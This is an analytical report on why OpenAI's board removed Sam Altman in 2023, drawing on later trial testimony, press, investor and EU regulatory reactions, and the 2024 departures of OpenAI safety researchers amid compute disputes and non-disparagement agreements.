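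McCauley gave a similar account, testifying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said that senior managers had brought them concerns, and that they were hearing about a culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty.

Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among top executives* reported. She said her issue with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot. She had supported his return because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman but no obvious reason to deny that safety was her complaint.

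Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider. He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" and had only wanted to build safe AI and share it with humanity. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged he had heard people call him deceptive.

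In that answer Altman mainly denied intending to mislead anyone. He accepted that there had been misunderstandings, which leaves open whether the directors had received false information. The complaint about the directors' procedure is easier to establish. They relied heavily on one executive's evidence and dismissed Altman without hearing his side, so some of the accusations may have had innocent explanations they never heard.

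### The best case for a safety reading

Several of Altman's alleged untruths were about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review certain models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's most advanced model at the time. When Toner checked, she found it had approved only one.

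Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. A powerful model had reached the public without the review that was meant to come first, so the problem went beyond a false or missing report.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has the best evidence. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied having said this, according to Hagey's reporting. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he knew about it only from Murati and did not know whether the model was eventually reviewed. Murati, however, heard Altman's claim directly, and when a lawyer asked her under oath whether he had been telling the truth,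 she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

These episodes can be read as a conflict between caution and commercial interests. Safety reviews take time, so a chief executive in a hurry to release products has a reason to avoid them. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reported that Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, wrote in *The Atlantic* that Altman had seemed to be trying to get around safety processes "for expediency".

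Hao also described fears about where this might lead. Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Fortune (2025). Sutskever said he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for AGI. McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted their control over the company's for-profit arm when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

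The directors' behaviour after the dismissal gives some support to the view that safety was part of the dispute. Toner said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, and most of her colleagues were open to handing OpenAI to Anthropic, a company that presented itself as more careful. Most boards would not have considered either. The quarrel that led to the alleged lie about McCauley also began with a paper in which Toner discussed AI safety.

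### Safety or honest oversight of safety

The known complaints about Altman concern his honesty. A dispute mainly about safety would have been over how much risk to accept, such as whether a model was too dangerous to release or needed more testing. Toner complained that Altman had misreported the approvals for the GPT-4 enhancements, and there is no sign that she thought the unapproved enhancements were dangerous. Even Zvi, who thinks that Altman deserved to be dismissed, wrote that the decision to release GPT-4 Turbo without a review "was not crazy", and objected instead to the lie about the lawyer's opinion.

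David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified at the trial that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer and had asked him to assume their version of events, so he was not confirming what Altman had done. But his argument doesn't depend on which side was right about the danger of any model, because directors can't decide how much risk to take if they don't know which reviews have taken place.

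A good reply is that honest reporting is part of safety, because a safety review gives no protection if managers can skip it and lie about having done so. The test in India is the best example, since a failure to follow the rules exposed people to a model that nobody had cleared. The directors therefore had safety reasons for caring about honesty, but it does not follow that they and Altman disagreed about AI risk. In public, at least, Altman shared many of their fears about AI, and he had warned about it in testimony to Congress earlier that year.

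The quarrel over Toner's paper didn't simply pit cautious people against reckless ones either. Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone and worried about him leading the way to artificial general intelligence, thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. A car company director who publicly praised a competitor's cars would probably have met the same reaction. The paper became a reason to dismiss Altman only because of what he allegedly told Sutskever about McCauley.

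The directors would probably have removed Altman even without the untruths about safety reviews. Sutskever's main charge was that Altman lied and set his executives against one another, and much of the memo was about how he treated colleagues. The alleged lie about McCauley threatened the board's independence regardless of its members' views on AI. The undisclosed fund and the launch of ChatGPT would also have troubled directors with no interest in AI risk. The board's choice of successors also does not suggest that it wanted to slow down. It first appointed Murati, who was already running the product teams, and then Shear, who wanted to keep selling the models.

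OpenAI was worth about $80 billion, and the directors of an ordinary company that successful might have tolerated a great deal from its chief executive. Toner and McCauley's background in effective altruism may have made them less willing to give Altman another chance. But D'Angelo and Sutskever voted with them, and Sutskever wrote the memo recommending dismissal.

All of these witnesses also had something to gain from explaining the dismissal as a matter of honesty. That explanation let the former directors avoid looking like zealots and let OpenAI say that its products were safe. According to Zvi, Altman's allies benefited more from the safety reading, because it made the board appear to have tried to destroy a successful company for an ideology. Zvi is himself worried about AI and had reason to defend people who share his concerns. Still, Toner and OpenAI were on opposite sides of the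 conflict, and both attribute the dismissal to a loss of trust.

The removal was therefore mainly a corporate dispute about Altman's honesty and the board's ability to oversee him. The directors believed he had misled them about several subjects, including safety, and they considered the deception more serious because it involved safety. The finding would change from a corporate dispute to a mixed one if WilmerHale's interviews or the directors' private messages showed that they were willing to keep him until they learned about the missing safety reviews.

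## How investors, commentators and lawmakers interpreted Altman's removal

Most of the evidence about why OpenAI's directors removed Altman came out between 2024 and 2026. In November 2023, outsiders had one sentence about his lack of candour, some anonymous briefings and the visible revolt within the company, and most of them concluded that the dispute was about safety. Among technology investors and commentators, that interpretation made people who worry about AI risk look like zealots who did not belong on a company's board. In Brussels and parts of Washington, people used the five-day crisis to argue for binding rules on AI companies.

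### How the safety reading spread

The directors gave no examples of Altman's dishonesty, partly to protect Murati, so other people supplied the explanations. By Saturday morning reporters had Brockman's version, and O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, quoted his statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". An OpenAI executive then said that the board had not acted "in response to malfeasance", which ruled out the most common reason for a sudden dismissal. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* treated the complaint about candour as a pretext. It cited the journalist Kara Swisher, who had described a conflict between the profit-making side of OpenAI under Altman and a nonprofit side "dedicated to more safety and caution".

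Headline writers soon presented Altman's removal as a war between two camps. "Doomers", in the industry's slang, fear that AI could destroy humanity, while "boomers", "boosters" or "accelerationists" want to build it faster. Two days after the dismissal, The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), with a subtitle about doomers and boomers "fighting for AI dominance". The magazine was much more confident in its headline than in its opening paragraph, which called the board's reasons unclear and attributed the talk about safety to rumours.

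By the end of the month journalists knew more, but they still interpreted the removal as a safety dispute. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), Mathew Ingram noted that several sources had dismissed the rumour about Q* and that the quarrel might look like "personal politics". He still treated it as "a microcosm of a broader tension" in AI research, and he quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the directors had tried to slow AI down but would speed it up instead. Ingram also simplified Hinton's departure from Google, writing that he had left specifically to raise the alarm.

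Once people had accepted one dispute as a fight over safety, they could use it to interpret the next. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) presented Altman's removal as the third clash between boosters and doomers at OpenAI, after the departure of Anthropic's founders and the release of ChatGPT. That sequence looks weaker now, since trust and power played a large part in the founders' departure. The article also treated the board's reported approach to Dario Amodei about a merger as a sign of how much safety had driven the dismissal. But the merger talks took place after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. The article appeared eight days after Shear's denial and does not mention it.

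People who sympathised with the directors described the same dispute as the directors' critics did, but thought the directors were right. Bill Echikson wrote for CEPA, a think tank, that by most reporters' accounts the dispute was "a classic money versus ethics conflict", and that money had won. Ann Skeet argued in a Fortune commentary that the directors had "made the right choice" and that between AI profits and ethics "it's no contest". WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported that Altman's return worried both people who feared an AI catastrophe and supporters of regulation.

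The finances of OpenAI's staff gave some support to this story of money defeating ethics. Altman's dismissal derailed a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman for money. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a former employee who had signed the letter called this a lie and said that people had "millions of dollars on the line". This single anonymous source also said that many colleagues distrusted Altman but thought the company would die if they did not sign, a fear that does not fit the story well.

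The board's critics and defenders agreed about why Altman was removed and differed only on who deserved to win, so neither group had much reason to check that explanation. Tech Policy Press pointed out that speculation about a breakthrough was also "a marketing boost" for OpenAI, because it made the company's products seem both powerful and fearsome.

### The backlash against effective altruism

Many critics thought the directors' links to effective altruism were enough to explain Altman's removal. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud at the beginning of November, and three days after Altman's dismissal Fortune (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX, though it said OpenAI's case was "more complicated". The Daily Beast's columnist wrote that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI". *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (Orlowski, 2023) called the movement the loser of the affair.

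OpenAI had made its board members' links to effective altruism look worse by denying them, because the denial made easily found facts look like secrets. Shortly before the dismissal, its spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists". But McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz funded much AI safety research.

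Two directors had real ties to effective altruism (EA), but critics then attributed such ties to the whole board. Orlowski wrote that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts". The news site Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to the movement, the third being D'Angelo. Lovely replied in Obsolete that the only evidence of D'Angelo's ties was that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana and shared some worries about AI. Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner on the movement's online forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. He also thought it absurd to count Sutskever as a sympathiser for fearing superintelligent machines, since Alan Turing had feared them too.

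The choice of Shear is better evidence for an ideological motive. In September 2023 he had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a "10 to a two", and The Daily Beast's columnist reasonably asked what else could explain his appointment. But he also wanted OpenAI to keep selling its models, and he was only the directors' second choice, after Murati.

The comparison with FTX also weakens the case of the people who made it. Lovely recalled that in April 2018, early employees of the trading firm Alameda Research tried to force out Bankman-Fried, its founder, because they thought he was dishonest and reckless. The employees, who were aligned with effective altruism, had no power to remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre still kept him as a trustee of its American branch until 2019. The movement's reputation, already damaged in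 2022 because its leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried too much, suffered again in 2023 because two of its members had stopped trusting Altman.

### What investors objected to

Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, published the best-known attack on the board while Altman was still out of his job. In an essay in The Information titled *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title, without naming her, as the kind that gives people a false sense of understanding entrepreneurs.

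Much of the essay, however, is not about AI risk. Khosla argued that founders run the best companies and that the benefits of good founders "far outweigh the risks of bad ones". An investor who believes this will object to almost any board that dismisses a founder, even for lying.

Khosla repeated the charge on 12 December at a conference that Robison (2023) covered for Fortune. He said that "misinformed board members" had been "applying the wrong religion", that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was comparable to that of an asteroid doing so, and that China was a far greater worry. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and another early investor in OpenAI, was milder at the same event. He called the dismissal "a failure of board governance" and said that people should discuss the risks of AI as long as they did not "fumble the future". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company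 Box, drew the lesson "Don't have weird corporate structures". Hoffman's and Levie's criticisms concerned governance, and would have applied equally if the board had dismissed Altman over the company's accounts.

Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on such governance "working as intended". He was criticising the governance mechanism rather than rejecting effective altruism, and he still thought the outcome was bad for AI risk. In support, he cited an online prediction market, which is weak evidence because its users are unrepresentative and easy to manipulate.

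Microsoft had the most money at stake and said it had known nothing beforehand. Its chief executive, Nadella, reportedly began planning Altman's return immediately (Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune article (2023) noted that the new directors, Taylor and Summers, had a reputation for being friendlier to investors. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, Microsoft acquired the right to appoint an observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Because an observer hears what directors are planning but has no vote, such a right protects an investor against surprises and is of little use for overruling a cautious board.

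OpenAI's lawyers later wrote to California's attorney general that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of the company's unusual structure. They made the claim in the May 2025 letter defending OpenAI's restructuring. Lovely thought it contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round had been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because a company can receive more offers than it needs even when some investors stay away. But the lawyers were trying to persuade an official who could block the restructuring, so they had a reason to make the old structure sound as damaging as possible.

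It is unclear from the letter whether these investors objected to the limits on their returns or to a board that could dismiss its chief executive without notice. SoftBank's response to OpenAI's later restructuring gives a clue. It had invested $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". The revised plan would remove the profit cap and require the directors of OpenAI's business to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. SoftBank could evidently accept a nonprofit with a mission, provided that the people running the business also had to consider its financial interests.

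Most of this evidence suggests that investors were concerned with control and returns, not hostile to safety. They also kept funding Anthropic, which advertised its caution, until its co-founders were each worth billions of dollars. Khosla rejected the fear of extinction outright, and others may have privately agreed with him. But Hoffman, Levie and even Tallinn all complained about a form of governance that had failed, and the first thing Microsoft demanded afterwards was a place in the boardroom. The failure probably hurt safety advocates anyway, because investors who thought Altman was removed over safety had learned to associate sudden, unexplained decisions with people who worry about AI.

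### The EU AI Act

In Brussels, the dismissal coincided with an argument about whether AI companies could regulate themselves. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and by November 2023 it was negotiating the final text with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The hardest question was how to treat foundation models, the large general-purpose systems, such as GPT-4, behind products like ChatGPT. Parliament wanted binding rules for their makers, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct.

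Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that the drama at OpenAI showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), which carried the Reuters story, also quoted the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who complained about a "lack of transparency" and dependence on "a few influential companies". Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, wrote that companies could hardly regulate AI when "even their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted".

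These arguments do not depend on the dispute being about safety. If directors cannot get reliable information from their chief executive, regulators have good reason to doubt the company's voluntary promises. The evidence that emerged later therefore weakened the attack on effective altruism much more than it weakened Benifei's point.

Benifei held his position before the affair, though. Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and by March 2023 he and his fellow negotiator Dragoș Tudorache had made a proposal covering systems such as ChatGPT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The talks reached deadlock on 10 November, a week before the dismissal (Bareis, 2023). Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* reported that Parliament's negotiators had walked out in protest at the three governments' stance.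 On 15 November Benifei was already defending including foundation models in the law and resisting a plan to leave the details to a future AI body, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The affair did not change the three governments' position either, at least at first. On 18 November, the day after the dismissal, they circulated a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies would publish technical descriptions of their models and face penalties only after repeated breaches. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They had broken with the Council presidency's approach some weeks earlier, so the paper was not a response to the dismissal.

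*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) suggested that the governments were protecting companies at home. Germany championed its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. In France, Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and an ally of President Macron, handled the company's lobbying. The French government saw the crisis at OpenAI partly as a chance to recruit, and its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, announced that Altman and his team were "welcome in France".

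Before the final round of talks, the Commission offered a compromise under which makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models would have to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this weak compared with what Parliament wanted and thought the negotiations would probably run into 2024. But the negotiators announced a political agreement on 9 December (Meyer, *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, 2023), after talks that continued through the night (Deutsch, *EU bureaucrats tangle late into the night*, 2023).

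Parliament won the main point, and the Act imposes binding duties on general-purpose AI, including technical documentation and controls on systemic risk. A later update to BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* explains that the European AI Office and national authorities can enforce these duties with penalties. Codes of conduct remain as a supplement to the law.

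The affair probably made voluntary codes harder to defend in public during the last three weeks of negotiation. There is no good evidence that it derailed the three governments' campaign, as Echikson speculated it might. Parliament would have insisted on binding rules anyway, and the negotiators had a strong reason to settle before the European elections in June 2024. Tudorache also said that the main disagreements were "interlinked" and needed solving in parallel, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A government may therefore have given way on foundation models in return for something it wanted elsewhere in the Act. Crediting the affair with the result would require a negotiator's testimony or a Council document showing that it changed a government's position.

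### The case against self-regulation in Washington and London

Lostri and colleagues drew the broadest lesson for lawmakers, calling meaningful self-regulation, "especially through clever corporate forms", a chimera. OpenAI had placed stricter limits on itself than almost any other technology company, yet its board lost within days because the staff and Microsoft could threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks for decades before concluding that companies would not protect the public without stronger accountability.

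Part of this argument depends on the safety reading. If the directors were not trying to slow AI down, their defeat does not show that commercial interests will always override caution. But the argument about corporate form still holds, and may even be stronger. One of a board's most basic jobs is to check that the chief executive tells the truth, and OpenAI's directors could not keep Altman out after dismissing him on those grounds. Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, told DailyAI that the board had power "on paper", while much of the real power lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft.

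A sceptic can reply that the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, they failed to persuade executives and employees that he had to go. They might have won if they had prepared the staff and published their reasons, and one failed attempt does not prove that corporate safeguards can never work. Toner and McCauley, who were among those directors, nevertheless sided with the lawyers. Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman’s Leadership* (2024) reported that they argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not withstand the pressure of profit and that AI companies needed outside oversight.

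In Washington, Altman's removal mostly reinforced existing views. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios (2023) that he saw more need than ever for "some rules of the road". A Democratic staffer told Axios that Altman's departure would change nothing, because Congress wrote policy "based on the products they're producing". Some congressional offices had found Altman's talk of existential threats a distraction from bias and job losses well before the board acted, and some people in Washington already suspected that his licensing proposals would entrench large companies.

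The safety reading also circulated in Washington. At a panel there on 22 November, experts treated the crisis as part of the wider debate about AI development. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reported that the directors had favoured slower and safer work. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, was more careful. On television, he mentioned the speculation about Q* but said nobody outside the company knew and that "OpenAI's board should tell us what the concerns were", according to The Daily Wire.

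Other people in Washington worried about Microsoft. When it looked as though Altman and most of his staff would move there, Steve Weber, a professor at Berkeley, told Axios that Microsoft was planning "the ultimate AI antitrust heist", effectively a takeover of OpenAI. He considered this a threat to both AI safety and competition.

The clearest official reaction in London also concerned competition. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2023), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the partnership and referred to recent changes in OpenAI's governance, "some of which involved Microsoft". The CMA's case page records that it decided only in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. Macfarlanes quotes the CMA's finding that Microsoft was an "influential actor, rather than driver of these events" in Altman's return.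 In February 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that the British government had adopted too narrow a view of AI safety and warned of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), but nothing connects this complaint to Altman's removal.

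## The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

The resignations of OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024 are the best evidence for reading AI company disputes as safety disputes. Several said openly that they were leaving because of how the company handled AI risk, and their main complaint was about a public promise OpenAI had made.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. OpenAI expected the usual methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail with systems much smarter than the people judging them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warns that such systems could cause human extinction and sets a four-year deadline for finding a solution. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the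 team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, test it, and then run it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining alignment work.

This needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips.

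Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that, Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said it got far less through the quarterly budget and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas. *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a brief summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

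OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but its promise was vague enough to allow some possible defences. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it would get equal amounts of computing power each year or most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have said that most of it was still to come, if it had not dissolved the team in its first year. It could also have counted other teams' research, because it had announced that the computing power was for the problem of superintelligence and that it expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20 percent of its computing resources on safety efforts across the whole company. That was a different promise, because in 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

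### Why Leike and his colleagues resigned

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Sutskever made no complaint, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence safely and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He had not worked at the company since Altman's return, so his vote to dismiss Altman is at least as good an explanation for his exit as a shortage of chips.

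Leike was much more direct. He wrote on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

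Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of the models under development than on theories about future ones. Two people equally afraid of AI could disagree about this approach, because research on systems that don't exist yet may turn out to be useless. A writer for the legal and security site Lawfare therefore went a little too far in concluding that OpenAI was probably "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". But if Altman and Brockman thought long-term research mattered less than testing, they had changed their minds since July 2023 without saying so.

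Office politics might also explain the team's troubles. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the November 2023 crisis. Sources also told him that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, they began while Sutskever was still chief scientist and a director, so resentment over his vote can't have caused them, though it may have made them worse.

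Leike's resignation was mainly about safety. Research managers often quarrel over budgets, but he wanted this budget to prevent a disaster that he thought AI could cause. If OpenAI's leaders had agreed with him about how urgent that was, they would probably have found the chips, and he would have had little reason to leave. He had an interest in criticising OpenAI, since he joined Anthropic later that month. However, the anonymous sources supported his account, and he gave it while OpenAI's exit terms still threatened the shares of former employees who criticised the company.

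Other researchers gave related reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and quit in April, told Vox that he had slowly stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders and "their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Like Dario Amodei, he both distrusted the leaders and feared AI, but he said exactly what he did not trust the leaders to do. When Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her exit on 22 May, she suggested that the company was sowing divisions (Fortune, 2024). She said she shared Leike's concerns but had decided to leave before hearing about his resignation.

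Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left by August, according to Fortune (2024). That number is a poor measure of how many left in protest, because people also left for other reasons. Fortune's list of departures included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who also moved to Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work, and denied that he was leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

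### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell belonged to another long-term group, the AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare the world for artificial general intelligence. The team worried, among other things, that a few companies might come to control most of the technology. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and OpenAI closed the team.

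Campbell testified about this in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. She said that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more in products while she worked there. When it dissolved her team, it offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue her work. Without such work, she said, it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice, which reported these words, also wrote that she placed the end of both teams in late 2024, though OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May of that year. About half of her colleagues also left the company, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

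Cross-examining her, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether AI development needed the enormous computing power that Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Although Musk's side had called her, she also gave testimony that did not help it, saying that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So signing that letter did not necessarily mean opposing caution.

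### What departing employees had to sign

Most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 said much less than Leike, and many had signed contracts forbidding them to criticise the company.

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as units in the company's profit-making arm. Employees earned these gradually, and would normally keep the units they had already earned, or "vested", for good. But in a leaked exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. By signing, the employee gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI and promised not to make disparaging statements that could harm its reputation. The employee also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family. If the employee broke these promises, OpenAI could sue for damages and take back the units.

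Employees who hesitated came under more pressure. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that in two cases the termination documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead said it could prevent him from selling them. The company's shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees could usually sell only in sales that OpenAI arranged. Someone excluded from those sales could be left with valuable equity that they couldn't turn into cash.

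Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing. He was therefore free to say that the agreement existed. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper published its terms in Vox.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. Days later, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman and other executives had signed them, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. Either he knew more than he said, or he approved this power over his employees' equity without noticing it. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause or knew how staff were using it. The exit letter carried the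 name of Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its exit papers and to release former staff from it unless it was mutual. Kwon apologised for the distress. In a letter to senators on 31 July, he said the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

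### Why silence was hard to interpret

A former employee who signed the agreement could not criticise OpenAI or explain why they couldn't. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why. An outsider could take this to mean that he had no serious complaint, or that he knew something terrible. By June he was publicly calling on AI companies to let their staff speak.

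*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI since 2017. When the post appeared, only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Some of the others worked in government or for organisations that tested AI models, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would have been a serious conflict of interest. The post invited anyone who was free of the agreement to say so, so that silence from the rest would be stronger evidence that they were still bound. But one former employee who had been released from the ban on criticism noticed that he might still have to keep the agreement's existence secret, so he asked OpenAI's permission before mentioning it.

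The agreements probably explain only part of the silence. A former employee who had moved to METR, which evaluates AI models, said the threat to her equity had never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over research partners and friends, and researchers' wish to look neutral all held back more criticism. Those pressures remained after OpenAI changed its agreements.

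The agreements covered every kind of criticism, and the earliest dated from when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so they don't show that it was hiding safety problems in particular. A company with no safety disputes might want such a contract to protect its reputation. But the agreements make it risky to infer people's motives from what they said, or didn't say, when they left.

### Executives and a disputed firing

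News coverage often added later departures to the same list. On 25 September 2024, Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research leader, announced that they were leaving. Murati said she wanted time and space to explore, McGrew said he wanted a break, and Zoph said he wanted new opportunities. Altman said they had made their decisions independently and amicably. Departing executives often say such things, and Murati had withheld her complaint that Altman was at times deceptive, which she later made under oath, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But that complaint was not about safety, and it makes little sense to say that Murati and McGrew left over the same dispute as Leike, because Kahn's sources named both of them in connection with the refusals of requests from Leike's team.

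Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, but OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. OpenAI considered a passage in it about planning for artificial general intelligence confidential. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against foreign spies, and that someone from human resources had told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

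Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can use a real breach of its rules as grounds to fire someone it already finds troublesome. The cause of his firing can't be determined without the document or the personnel file.

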